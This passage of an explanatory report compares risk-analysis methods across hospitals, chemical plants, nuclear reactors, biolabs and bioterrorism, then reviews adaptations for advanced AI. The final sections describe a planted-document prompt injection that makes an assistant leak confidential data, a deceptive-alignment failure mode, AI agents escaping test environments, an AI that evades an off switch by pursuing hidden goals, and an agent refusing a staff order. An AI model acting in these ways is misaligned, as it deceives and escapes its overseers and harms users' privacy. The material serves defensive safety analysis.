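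The FMEA team found 72 risks and the SWIFT team 61. More than half of the risks on each list had no match, even a partial one, on the other. Of the 12 risks that the FMEA team rated most serious, none had a full match on the SWIFT list. Potts and colleagues used capture-recapture to estimate that there were 190 risks in total, counting each partial match as half. By the same count, the two teams together had found about 110 of them.

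The FMEA and SWIFT teams had different members, and the FMEA team had six hours while the SWIFT team had two, so nobody can tell how much of the disagreement came from the methods. Some of it may also have come from how the researchers matched the lists, since two of them did this independently and agreed only moderately on which risks were the same. If a researcher counts one risk in two wordings as two risks, the overlap looks too small and the estimated total too large, so these estimates can be too high or too low.

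Potts and colleagues also had earlier incident investigations and staff interviews from the clinic, which strongly indicated that the most serious risks arose when patients moved between the clinic and other services, such as their family doctors. Both teams largely missed these risks because the diagram covered only work the clinic controlled. The FMEA team did ask whether patients understood their treatment, but set the question aside because it did not fit the structure of the analysis. Capture-recapture cannot correct for this gap, because two teams that start from an incomplete diagram can agree perfectly and still miss what it leaves out.

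### Scores and staff time

Even people with the same list disagree about how bad the failures are. At the cancer centre, a facilitator listed 34 failure modes, and two oncologists, two physicists and three radiographers scored them separately. For 17 of the 34, their ratings of severity, occurrence or detection differed by more than five points on a ten-point scale. The team then met and agreed on one score for each, which made the scores on the worksheet look far more certain than the individual ratings had been.

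The ranking method changed the result again. When Gilmore and Rowbottom ranked the agreed scores by RPN, the top failure was coaching a patient's breathing unnecessarily, and treating the wrong patient did not make the top ten. When they ranked by severity first, treating the wrong patient came near the top. Only four failures appeared in both top-ten lists.

The whole exercise took about 30 hours of staff time, and many hospitals struggle to find that much. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (Färlin-Helin, Narsakka and colleagues, 2026) describes the method's introduction in a Finnish children's hospital. Over six months staff proposed 19 topics but completed only eight analyses. Seven of the other 11 were not completed for lack of time. In three cases the person in charge considered an analysis unnecessary, and one unit was interested but found no suitable process.

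The eight analyses took little time for what they produced. Teams of three to six people met for two to four hours in total, found 59 failure modes and planned 52 corrective actions. Färlin-Helin and colleagues conclude that the method suits such a hospital, but note that FMEA studies seldom report whether failures became rarer afterwards. The topics that staff dropped are a different kind of gap from those in the other experiments. The head of a unit or process decided whether to analyse it, so a danger that this person didn't see could escape analysis.

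*Failure mode and effects analysis too little for too much?* (Dean Franklin, Shebl and Barber, 2012), by the team behind the antibiotics experiment, reviewed the evidence from health care and advised against using FMEA scores to decide which failures to fix. It did find value in having people from different professions map a process together. This fits the experiments, in which teams agreed well on how the work is done but poorly on which failures matter most.

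### Seven teams, one ammonia plant

Most of the hospital staff were new to these methods, and professional risk analysts might agree more often. A European project called ASSURANCE tested this between 1998 and 2001. Seven organisations, including a safety regulator, a consultancy and several research institutes, analysed the same plant, which could store 15,000 tonnes of refrigerated ammonia and another 1,000 tonnes under pressure. Six used probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which combines fault and event trees with probabilities to estimate how often harm will occur. The seventh counted the barriers that would have to fail before an accident.

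*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports that all seven teams identified the most important accidents, a much better result than the hospitals had. The six PRA teams also largely agreed on which accidents were the most and least likely. The seventh team's ranking was quite different because that team had counted barriers without judging how strong each one was.

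The teams agreed less on how often accidents would happen. For a break in one ten-inch pipe, their estimates ranged from once in 2,500 years to once in 50 million years. Much of this difference came from a misunderstanding about how much pipe to count, since one team had considered 10 metres and others 900. After the teams agreed on the length and the hours of use, the highest estimate for that pipe was about six times the lowest. For seven of the 11 accidents that the teams had in common, the remaining difference between the highest and lowest estimates was a factor of 100 or less.

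The largest remaining disagreement, a factor of 14,000, concerned the arm that connects a truck to the plant. One team had included accidental movement of the truck, a defective flange and a badly connected arm. The team had no general failure data for these causes, so it guessed, and the guesses made up most of its total estimate. Lauridsen and colleagues call this estimate exceptionally pessimistic and point out that the spread would be much smaller without it. Perhaps it was too high, but the other teams may have agreed partly because they left out causes that are hard to quantify.

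An error range around each estimate would not have warned readers about these differences. Lauridsen and colleagues cite an earlier European exercise on systems reliability, which Amendola described in a nuclear engineering journal in 1986. Each team's error range in that exercise was significantly narrower than the spread between the teams' best estimates. A team can calculate how uncertain its inputs are, but its range does not cover the choices that another team would have made differently.

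The teams also disagreed about the harm an accident would do. One team estimated that if a pressurised tank ruptured in unfavourable weather, the zone in which the gas could kill 1% of people would extend 570 metres, while another estimated 3,800 metres. If a ship's tank spilled ammonia onto water, the estimates ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres, partly because the teams' assumptions about how much of the ammonia would evaporate ranged from 8% to 60%. A planner deciding where to allow houses would get a very different answer depending on which team the town had hired.

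Yet one decision was the same whichever team made it. For accidents with a frequency of once in 100,000 years, the teams estimated that between 20 and 2,000 people would be affected, based on an invented population that lived unusually close to the plant. Every estimate exceeded the Dutch safety limit of 10 people at that frequency. A very uncertain estimate can still be good enough for a decision if its whole range falls on one side of the limit.

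### FMEA against STPA

Supporters of STPA argue that it finds dangers that FMEA misses, especially when no part has failed. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) tested both on a car system that warns the driver of an obstacle ahead and brakes if the driver does not react. One analyst had already applied STPA. A colleague who had not seen the results then applied FMEA to the same system description.

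The STPA analyst listed 22 hazards and the FMEA analyst listed 21. Sulaman and colleagues use "hazard" broadly, to include failures and unsafe commands. They count 13 hazards as shared, but two entries on the STPA list each match two on the FMEA list. Of the 30 distinct hazards, 11 appear in both analyses, 11 only in the STPA and eight only in the FMEA.

STPA had some of the advantages its supporters expect. It gave more detailed causes, such as delayed messages between components, and only STPA found hazards from interactions between components that the other method had missed. But FMEA also found hazards of this kind, which made up more than a quarter of the hazards that both methods identified. Sulaman and colleagues found no significant difference in the types of hazard that the two methods revealed.

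Each method had only one analyst, so the differences could have come from the people as easily as from the methods. No one had a complete list of the system's real hazards to check the findings against. The result is therefore a poor basis for choosing between FMEA and STPA. Because either method alone would have missed at least eight of the 30 hazards, there is good reason to use both.

### Language models as analysts

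FMEA takes a lot of time and depends heavily on experts' experience, according to *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026). Researchers have therefore begun to test whether language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can do part of the work.

In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built a tool in which a language model carries out an STPA. For every command, the tool creates four empty slots, one for each way the command could be unsafe. The model must fill every slot, either by describing such a case or by explaining why none applies. With models from five companies, the tool produced between 45 and 183 unsafe commands per system.

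Tetteh and colleagues then had models analyse the tool itself and counted how many of 29 safety principles for such tools the models identified. A pair of stronger models identified 26 and a weaker pair 15, so newer models may well do better. But Tetteh and colleagues had derived some of the principles using STPA, and they scored the analyses by searching for set patterns of words. The test measures how fully a model reproduces a known list, which is easier than finding a failure that nobody has listed.

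Repeatability was a problem here too. An early run seemed to cover all the principles about running the tool, but the researchers did not get the same result when they repeated it under controlled settings. Their first method of comparing models also treated two models as disagreeing completely just because they gave the same controller different names. A later version matched entries by shared words, but for most kinds of entry, agreement was still 43 to 61 percentage points higher when entries were compared by meaning.

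A language model can produce ten analyses much faster than a hospital team can produce one, so it can quickly add failures to a list. But agreement among models is probably weaker evidence that the list is complete than agreement among people from different professions, because the models learn from much of the same text and may miss the same failures.

### Larger and less familiar systems

The antibiotics process was small, and the people who analysed it knew it well. They could have remembered past cases of missing doses or looked them up in their own incident database. Nobody has comparable experience of an engineered pandemic, or of the failure of AI systems that a whole economy relies on, so teams analysing those risks are unlikely to agree more closely.

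The hospital teams were mostly beginners with a few hours to spare. A government could pay specialists for years, and they might agree more. The ammonia plant exercise partly supports this, because the professionals named the same main accidents, and agreeing on definitions removed much of the spread. But ammonia storage is a mature technology, and the teams could draw on 18 published sources of failure data and methods. Analysts of a new technology would have to guess much more often, as one team did about the truck.

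The numbers themselves do not apply to other risks. Nobody can estimate how many failures an analysis of a power grid has missed from the 64 missing in a drug process, or assume that estimates for a pandemic would differ by a factor of only 100.

The boundary problem does carry over to whole societies, and it is likely to be worse there. The warfarin clinic had a few important links to other services, while a national electricity supply depends on links among many separate organisations. Each organisation could analyse its own part carefully and still leave out the same connections. Potts and colleagues recommend that analysts record every issue outside the scope and regularly review whether to widen it. Separate teams could also map the system before seeing anyone else's map, so that they do not all repeat the omissions in a single diagram.

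## Past analyses of technologies that could harm a whole society

The teams that analysed the ammonia plant agreed on which accidents mattered most but not on how often they would happen. Reviewers have reached similar conclusions about government-commissioned analyses of technologies that could harm a whole country. The analysts found weak points and ranked options fairly well, but the reviewers seldom trusted the analysts' absolute probabilities, and in one case the reviewers rejected the ranking too.

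### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission wanted to know how much risk nuclear power plants posed to the public. Nobody could estimate this by counting accidents, because even by 1975 American commercial plants had run for only about 200 reactor-years (years of operation added up across all reactors) and no core had melted. The commission therefore recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to calculate the risk. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes his plan as the first probabilistic risk assessment of its kind. It also reports that Stephen Hanauer, the official who discussed the plan with him, wondered whether they should dare to attempt it.

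The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known by its report number, WASH-1400, took three years, 60 people and about $4 million. Rasmussen's team drew event trees for initial failures, such as a broken cooling pipe, and fault trees for the safety systems. It estimated failure probabilities from data on pumps, pipes and valves and on mistakes by operators and maintenance staff. It then calculated the harm for 140,000 combinations of radioactive release, weather and nearby population.

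The team put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. For the 100 reactors the country expected to have by 1980, that meant a one in 200 chance of a melt each year. The team expected most melts to do little harm outside the plant. It estimated that an accident killing 1,000 or more people would happen about once in a million years among all 100 reactors, the same rate it estimated for a meteorite killing that many. It gave the uncertainty in its probabilities as a factor of five in either direction.

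These comparisons counted only deaths soon after an accident, because the team had no figures on delayed deaths from other kinds of disaster. At a frequency of one in a million per reactor-year, the team expected fewer than 10 early deaths but about 170 extra cancers a year, mostly over a few decades, or about 5,000 cancers if that rate held for 30 years. The report gave both kinds of figure, but its main graphs of deaths showed only early deaths.

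The team admitted that it could not prove it had considered every accident, but argued that it was unlikely to have missed anything important, because a large release of radioactive material can happen only if the fuel melts, and physicists know what can melt it. Most analysts cannot make such a strong argument, because few technologies have a single step that every catastrophe must involve.

In 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission appointed a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the method sound. They could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain the error ranges were too narrow. Lewis said "That's exactly right" when the presenter asked him, in a television interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer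 Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, whether this meant the findings might be right but nobody could check.

Lewis and colleagues had found that the team did not deal adequately with common-cause failures, which probably made its estimate too low. The team had also borrowed cautious assumptions from regulators and ignored operators' ability to improvise during an accident, which made the estimate too high. The reviewers could not tell whether the estimate was too high or too low overall. They were also unconvinced by the study's conclusion that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added almost nothing to the risk.

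The industry's consultants disagreed about the probabilities. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study's central estimate was most likely 12 times too high and, if too low, was low by a factor of less than four. But the same report estimated that the error bars were 13 times too small, so the consultants agreed with Lewis's main complaint.

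The study was more useful for identifying three important contributors to the risk, which were small leaks of coolant, human error, and transients (disturbances, such as a loss of outside power, that force a reactor to shut down). In September 1978 Lewis and colleagues complained that the regulator's research and rules did not reflect these findings. Six months later a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in an accident that combined all three contributors.

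In response to the review, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its support for the study's executive summary and numerical estimate of overall risk, according to the decision as quoted by the campaign group WISE International. The commission kept the study's method. In 1989 it published a draft successor covering five plants, and ordered a peer review because the results would influence its policy on severe accidents.

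Absolute risk estimates still depend on who calculates them, despite better data and models. *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (Lochbaum, 2017), written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, compares the regulator's and the industry's estimates of the risk of core damage for the same events. The industry's estimates averaged 11.8% of the regulator's for the ten most serious events of 1969 to 1979, and 12.7% for ten serious violations since 2000. Lochbaum concludes that the gap has barely narrowed.

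His figures show more progress than that. The first average includes Three Mile Island, where both sides put the risk at 100% because the core did melt. The other nine events average 2%, so the gap has shrunk from about fiftyfold to about eightfold. Lochbaum also chose events that the regulator had rated as serious, which favours cases where its estimates were high. Still, an eightfold gap is large for two groups of specialists who apply the same method to the same events.

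### The animal-disease laboratory in Kansas

In the next case, the official risk estimate changed by a factor of about 1,000 within two years. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) planned a high-containment laboratory for animal diseases in Manhattan, Kansas, near large numbers of cattle. Its scientists would study foot-and-mouth disease, a highly contagious infection of cattle and pigs. According to the National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment*, Congress ordered a risk assessment of the site and blocked construction money until the Council, which advises the government on science, had reviewed the assessment.

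The department's 2010 assessment called the risk extremely low. It gave probabilities for separate routes of escape but did not add them up over the laboratory's planned life of 50 years. The reviewers did so in the National Research Council's *Overall Assessment, Findings, and Concluding Remarks*. From the department's own figures they got a chance of nearly 70% that the virus would escape and cause an infection outside, at a cost of $9 billion to $50 billion. The yearly chance *p* that gives this result follows from

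1 − (1 − *p*)⁵⁰ = 0.70, so *p* ≈ 0.024

A risk of 2.4% a year, split among several routes, can look small in a table. The reviewers thought even 70% might be too low, because the analysts had left out important dangers, such as the daily washing of the animal pens, which would put much more virus into the air than the assessment assumed. Like the omitted doses in the hospital experiments, this was an everyday event that people who did the work could have pointed out.

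Congress ordered a second assessment and again withheld the money. In 2012 the department reported a 0.11% chance of a release over 50 years, or one in 46,000 per year. The yearly figure was about 1,100 times lower than the one implied in 2010. The architects had finished more of the design by then, which may explain part of the change. The National Research Council's *Overall Assessment, Findings, and Conclusions* attributed much of the rest to questionable assumptions.

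The analysts had treated every event as independent. For at least one escape route, they had also assumed that the staff would make several times fewer mistakes than similarly skilled workers in similar laboratories. If three optimistic estimates are multiplied together and each is ten times too low, the result is 1,000 times too low, although each estimate may look reasonable by itself. The National Research Council noted that the department had described its inputs as conservative.

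The department also changed its ranking of the likely causes of a release. In 2010 it considered human error the most likely cause, and the reviewers agreed. In 2012 it rated earthquakes and tornadoes as about 20 times more likely to cause a release than day-to-day operations. The reviewers disagreed and found that the analysts had used a measure of ground shaking suited to taller buildings, which may have exaggerated the earthquake hazard by a factor of 20. The analysts had also ignored how strongly the laboratory was designed to resist earthquakes and wind. A manager who trusted the new ranking might have spent money on thicker walls instead of the staff training that was needed.

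The second assessment also relied on countermeasures that did not exist. It assumed that the country would have much better plans for detecting and controlling an outbreak by 2020, when the laboratory was due to open, but the reviewers saw no sign that the necessary capabilities were on the way. They concluded that the assessment was "technically inadequate in critical respects". They added that the flaws in the analysis did not mean the building was poorly designed, and they considered its plans sound.

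The dispute had limited influence on the decision. In 2010 the chair of the review left it to policy makers to decide whether the risks were acceptable (Lawrence Journal-World, 2010). Agri-Pulse's *Kansas lawmakers urge construction of bio defense facility* (2012) reports that the state's senators and governor issued a joint statement supporting the project on the day of the second review. The government later built the laboratory in Manhattan, Kansas.

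### Comparing viruses without absolute numbers

In October 2014 the US government paused funding for some *gain-of-function research*, experiments that give a virus new or stronger traits. The government wanted to know whether the knowledge gained was worth the added danger. According to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*, the consultancy Gryphon Scientific received a $1.1 million contract to analyse the risks and benefits.

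The consultancy compared work on modified strains of influenza and coronaviruses with work on natural strains, and with other ways of getting the same benefits. Casagrande's team calculated the risk of accidents by multiplying the probability that an accident infects someone outside containment, the probability that the outbreak escapes local control, and the consequences if it spreads worldwide (Casagrande, 2016, *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*). The team used fault trees for the laboratory accidents and interviewed people who did the work to fill gaps in the literature. It estimated that only a small minority of accidents with the most contagious influenza strains would cause a local outbreak, and that only a minority of those outbreaks would become pandemics.

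The team expressed the chance of a laboratory infection only as a ratio. The chance from work on pandemic influenza strains in a high-containment laboratory was 0.10 times the chance from work on seasonal influenza in an ordinary laboratory, with a range of 0.07 to 0.15.

In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (2017), two of the analysts, Ritterson and Casagrande, explain why they could not provide the estimates of absolute risk that the government had asked for. Human error was the main source of risk. In one scenario, a worker was about 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm than the exhaust fan was to fail. Yet they found only one source of error rates measured in biological laboratories, so they had to borrow most of their rates from aerospace and nuclear power. The United States also had no comprehensive record of laboratory accidents and near misses,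 and did not know how many high-containment laboratories were operating.

A ratio can avoid some of this ignorance. Suppose *h* is the unknown rate of human error, and *a* and *b* stand for everything else that affects the risk of two experiments. Then

risk of A ÷ risk of B = (*h* × *a*) ÷ (*h* × *b*) = *a* ÷ *b*

The unknown rate cancels out if it is the same in both experiments. This is a reasonable assumption for two strains in the same laboratory. It is weaker for different laboratories, because their staff follow different procedures, so the range of 0.07 to 0.15 may well be too narrow.

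The analysts also didn't know how often somebody would steal a virus or an infected animal, so they calculated how often such a theft would have to infect a member of the public to match the risk from accidents. The answer was once every 50 to 200 years. Casagrande concluded from the record of past incidents that security deserved as much consideration as safety. Policy makers who disagree about the true frequency can still use a threshold like this, as long as they agree on whether the frequency is above or below it.

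Ratios still omit the absolute risk, which the government needed to know. A modification that makes an accident ten times more likely may be tolerable if the original risk was one in a billion, and intolerable if it was one in 1,000. Ritterson and Casagrande say that the lack of absolute numbers left open what level of risk was acceptable to begin with, which distracted people from the policy questions.

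Klotz had less than a month to review the Gryphon report, which runs to about 1,000 pages, and his *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* (2015) covers only the chapter on accidents. Lewis and colleagues had earlier complained that the reactor study's calculations were so hard to follow that few outsiders could review them properly.

The analysis informed the findings of the government's biosecurity advisory board, NSABB (2016). The board also recommended a national database of laboratory incidents and near misses, partly because the analysts had pressed for one. The White House left the database out of its January 2017 guidance, and the government had not committed to collecting the missing data that the analysis had identified as most important. In March 2017 the two analysts called for $5 million a year for research and tracking, about 0.1% of one federal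 health institute's budget.

### When the danger can think

These models cover accidental failures of equipment and people. In 2006 DHS applied the same approach to bioterrorism, where the harm is deliberate. It wanted to rank 28 pathogens and toxins by risk so that the government could decide which countermeasures to develop.

The National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* notes that the department based its method on reactor safety analysis. The department's event tree had 17 stages, from the first decision to attack to the response. Experts supplied a probability for each branch, both for the attackers' choices and for events such as detection by the authorities. The model therefore treated a terrorist's choice of target as a chance event, like whether a valve opens.

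The Council's committee objected in 2008 that attackers, unlike valves, study the defences and pick the weakest point. In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, committee members Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008) argued that a model should predict attackers' choices by calculating which action best serves their goals.

An invented example shows why this matters for countermeasures. Suppose an attack would cause $10 billion of damage at target A and $9 billion at target B, and that experts give A an 80% chance of being chosen. The expected damage from one attack is

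0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 9 = $9.8 billion

The government then protects A, so that an attack there would cause only $1 billion of damage. If the analysts keep the old probabilities, the expected damage falls to

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 9 = $2.6 billion

The protection saves $0.8 billion, because attackers who notice it will go to B instead and cause $9 billion of damage there. The event tree put the saving at $7.2 billion, nine times the real figure.

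Parnell and colleagues also used the attacks of 11 September 2001 as an analogy. They argued that an analyst before the attacks would have multiplied a small probability for the target by another for the weapon and dismissed the risk as insignificant. This argument is weaker, because any single scenario may deserve a low probability beforehand, and an event tree adds up the risk from all scenarios. The analogy also relies on knowing which scenario came true.

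DHS (2008) rejected much of the criticism. It replied that intelligence analysts had already considered terrorists' goals when they gave their probabilities, and that one member of the committee had accepted that this was possible. It also argued that the committee's alternative overestimated terrorists, because attackers can only always choose the most damaging option if they know which one it is, and even the government's sophisticated models could not always predict that. A realistic model would need to include what the attackers believe would happen, which nobody knew.

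Expert probabilities can reflect what attackers want when the experts give them, which may be good enough for ranking current threats. But they become outdated when the government adds a defence, and the model needed thousands of probabilities for each pathogen, so asking the experts again for every possible countermeasure would be an enormous job. A model of perfectly informed attackers avoids that problem but may lead the government to prepare for attacks that no real group would think of or be able to carry out. Running both kinds of model would at least show which countermeasures look good under either assumption. The committee members recommended using several models.

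The other big dispute was over DHS's decision to divide every result by the total, so that the 28 risks added up to one. The Council objected that readers could no longer recover the absolute risk. DHS answered that its senior officials had asked for relative risk, and that it could easily undo the step.

Relative figures are enough to decide which threat to address first, but they can't show progress. If the government halved all 28 risks, the chart would look the same. If it eliminated one risk, the shares of the other 27 would rise even though they were no more dangerous.

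DHS had some evidence that its ranking was sound, because a much simpler scoring method had confirmed 75% to 80% of its priorities. This agreement supports the complicated arithmetic more than the judgements behind it, since the same organisation produced both rankings. The committee concluded that the government should not base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected it. DHS promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in later editions.

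### War by mistake and human extinction

A nuclear war can also begin by mistake. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) used a fault tree to model a war in which one country mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches its missiles in response. It treated false alarms as random events occurring at some average rate. This assumption fits sensor and computer errors much better than it fits terrorist acts. The tree also had to include the chance of a crisis between the two countries and the chance that a leader would believe the alarm and launch.

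The structure is easy to follow with invented numbers. If a serious false alarm occurs once in ten years, the countries are in a crisis 1% of the time, and a leader would launch in one of every ten such cases, the yearly probability of war is

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler could use public records of past false alarms and crises for the first two numbers. They had no comparable record for the last number, because no leader has ever launched nuclear missiles in response to a false alarm. The first two numbers may also depend on each other, since forces on high alert during a crisis may produce more alarms. For both reasons, the absolute result is very uncertain.

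The tree is still useful for comparing countermeasures. Better sensors reduce false alarms, direct contact between governments may shorten crises, and procedures that give leaders more time make a mistaken launch less likely. Halving any one of the three numbers halves the risk, whatever their true values are. But the tree covers only wars that start by mistake, so it cannot show whether slower launch procedures would also weaken deterrence and make a deliberate attack more likely.

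Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) apply similar reasoning to human extinction in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*. They divide the defences into three layers. *Prevention* stops a catastrophe from starting, *response* keeps it from reaching a global scale, and *resilience* lets some people survive and recover even if it does. For an engineered pandemic, these might be laboratory safety, rapid isolation of cases, and isolated communities with their own food. The probability of extinction is

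P(prevention fails) × P(response fails, if prevention has failed) × P(resilience fails, if both have failed)

Halving any one of the three halves the total. Work on one layer usually gets harder as the easy improvements run out, so Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg argue that investing significantly in all three is usually best. They also warn of conditions that weaken several layers at once. For example, a war between great powers could make an engineered pandemic more likely and prevent countries from cooperating to contain it. The timekeeping module in the imaginary grid poses the same problem on a smaller scale.

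The scheme organises countermeasures more than it analyses any particular danger, and nobody can test its last layer against experience. Its main advantage is that people can use it to find a neglected layer without knowing the total probability.

The reactor and gain-of-function analysts were also most convincing when they compared dangers, because errors that affect both sides of a comparison tend to cancel out. In Kansas, however, the errors understated some risks and overstated others, so neither the ranking nor the total was reliable. Governments had also asked whether to rely on nuclear power, build the laboratory or fund the experiments at all, and those decisions require at least a rough estimate of the size of the risk as well as a ranking.

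## Analyses of advanced AI

Analysts of advanced AI have tried to rank its dangers and estimate their size. They have less information than the reactor analysts had, because no country has yet suffered an AI catastrophe and nobody can list the parts of a modern AI model. They have still adapted PRA, FMEA, fault trees and STPA to AI. The results are most useful for the equipment and rules around a model, and least useful for the model itself and for harm that builds up slowly.

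### Early trees

In 2017 Barrett and Baum, who had also worked on the fault tree of accidental nuclear war, modelled how an artificial superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) could cause a catastrophe. According to Touzet and colleagues, Barrett and Baum used fault trees to find combinations of events and conditions that could lead to one. They didn't estimate probabilities, and saw the model as a foundation for later quantitative work.

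In 2023 Critch and Russell published a decision tree that sorts societal-scale risks by who is accountable for the harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lists the six types. In the first, responsibility is spread so widely that nobody in particular is accountable. In the next two, an AI's impact is bigger or worse than its makers expected. The other three are wilful indifference to harm, criminals using AI as a weapon, and states doing the same. This sorting can help a government choose between criminal law and rules for companies, but an analyst still has to work out how each harm would happen and how likely it is.

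### From an AI system to a harmed society

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of PRA that goes further than other current schemes towards analysing risks to whole societies. It replaces the parts list with a list of *aspects* of the system: its capabilities (such as planning), its specialist knowledge (such as biology), its affordances (such as internet access), and the areas of life where it could do harm. Assessors take each aspect in turn and imagine it at its highest plausible level while the others stay the same. This can reveal harms that only the current limit on that aspect prevents.

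For each aspect, they look for harm from incompetence, where the system fails at something people want, as when a chatbot invents a refund rule. They also look for harm from competence, where the system succeeds at something people do not want, such as planning an effective attack on a power grid. An ordinary FMEA can easily miss this second kind because the system has done its task well.

The assessors then write out each pathway from the system to the harm in six parts. One of the worked examples is an AI assistant that looks up answers in a library of documents:

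| Part of the pathway | Example |
|---|---|
| Aspect of the system | It can add outside documents to its library |
| Hazard close to the system | An attacker can plant a document with misleading data or hidden instructions |
| Intermediate step | The system adds the document to the library |
| How the risk spreads | The system retrieves the document while answering a routine question and follows the instructions |
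| Hazard close to society | It sends confidential data to an outsider |
| Area of harm | People's privacy and security |

Assessors estimate the likelihood by giving each step a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened, then multiplying the probabilities. Suppose there is a 30% chance that someone plants such a document this year, a 30% chance that the system then stores and retrieves it, and a 30% chance that it then sends the data. The result is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027. These numbers are invented. Real estimates would be rough, so assessors record only a band, here between one in 100 and one in ten. Most of the bands cover a factor of ten.

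Severity has six levels, which the scheme also defines by money, unemployment, environmental damage and other measures:

| Severity level | Deaths | Example of similar severity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 or more | A bad crash involving several cars |
| 2 | 20 or more | A plane crash |
| 3 | 700 or more | Hurricane Katrina |
| 4 | 40,000 or more | The Iraq War |
| 5 | 3.5 million or more | The Second World War |
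| 6 | 500 million or more | A third world war |

The thresholds above the first level come from multiplying 21 successively by 34, 55, 89 and 144, and rounding the results. These are consecutive Fibonacci numbers, so the levels get wider towards the top. Wisakanto and colleagues chose this pattern because the effects of AI can cascade through a society. The scale can distinguish between larger death tolls, whereas an FMEA severity scale reaches its top level at a single death. However, 500 million deaths and human extinction still share a level.

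Finally, a table converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9. If the leaked data caused $50 million of damage, the pathway above would have severity 1 and risk level 4. Bowles's main objection to the RPN does not apply here, because the bands stand for real quantities. But the bands are so wide that very different risks can share a level. A one in 2,000 chance of 400 million deaths and a one in 50 million chance of 500 million deaths are both at level 6, although the expected number of deaths is 200,000 in the first case and 10 in the second.

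The summary can also understate the total risk. It shows the highest level in each group of aspects, so that averaging does not hide the worst pathways. Suppose assessors find 50 independent pathways to a severity 5 disaster, each with a one in 2,000 chance. Each is at level 6, so the summary shows 6, but the chance that at least one happens is about 2.5%, which belongs at level 8. The first assessment of the Kansas laboratory hid a large total in the same way. Here, though, a second output counts the scenarios in each pair of bands, so a careful reader could add them up.

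Wisakanto and colleagues chose breadth over depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. This is a reasonable choice for a government that doesn't yet know which dangers matter. When they published, their workbook was in its first user tests and they hadn't published any case studies, so there is little evidence on whether two teams using it would find the same pathways or choose the same bands.

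### Two FMEA entries

Touzet and colleagues apply FMEA to a model's alignment mechanism, the training that should make it pursue its designers' aims. In a common form of this training, people judge a model's answers, and the model learns to give answers of the kind they prefer. The example contains these entries:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failure mode | Deceptive alignment: the system appears to share its designers' aims but does not |
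| Cause | Training rewards answers that trick the human reviewers |
| Effect | Harmful actions that nobody asked for, with economic or physical damage |
| Severity | Catastrophic |
| Occurrence | Low but not zero |
| Detection | Extremely unlikely |

Touzet and colleagues conclude that the extreme score justifies a large investment in further analysis and countermeasures. This is sensible, but an RPN would not support it well. With illustrative ratings of 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 10 for detection, the RPN is 200, only slightly higher than the 192 for the faulty battery meter in the imaginary grid.

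Developers would also find it difficult to rate this failure again after adding a countermeasure. To show that a new test has made deception easier to detect, they need deceptive models to try it on. They can train some on purpose, but deception that arises in ordinary training may look different.

Pan, Hong and Xie offer a more practical worksheet in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026). They sort failures into four levels: technical components, the loop in which a system plans and acts, the conduct of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools), and networks of agents together with their governance. Their AI-FMEA lists 12 failure modes. In one, an AI escapes its test environment, as happened several times in 2026. The causes include weakened safeguards, an unintended route to the internet, and test targets that overlap with real ones. The warning signs include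 traffic across the boundary and attempts to probe live systems. The countermeasures are to verify the targets, allow connections only to approved destinations, plant decoys that raise an alarm, and isolate the system automatically.

This worksheet has no ratings, so a team cannot decide from it alone what to fix first. But an engineer can build and test every countermeasure in the entry without understanding how the model works internally.

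### An off switch in working order

Barrett and colleagues (a different Barrett from the one who worked on the fault trees) use STPA to study how people lose control of systems that contain AI. They begin with a simple loop in which a human controller sends commands to a process that includes an AI and receives information about the process. For each element of the loop, they list ways AI could cause a loss of control, which analysts can use as prompts when studying a real system.

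One entry concerns the choice between letting an AI continue and switching it off. The hazard is that the system no longer meets a safety constraint. The unsafe action is failing to switch the AI off, or letting it run too long. The cause is a wrong process model. The controller assumes that the AI has the goals its designers intended, but it has different goals and obeys commands only when they don't interfere with those goals. Testing only the switch might therefore reveal no fault.

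The longer example is an imaginary intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to monitor chats for bomb threats. In one scenario, the staff order the agent to flag every chat that contains a certain word. It does not comply, because the false alarms would overwhelm the people who check the flags. The staff then force it to comply, which makes them more likely to miss a real threat. Requiring the AI to always obey would not prevent this failure.

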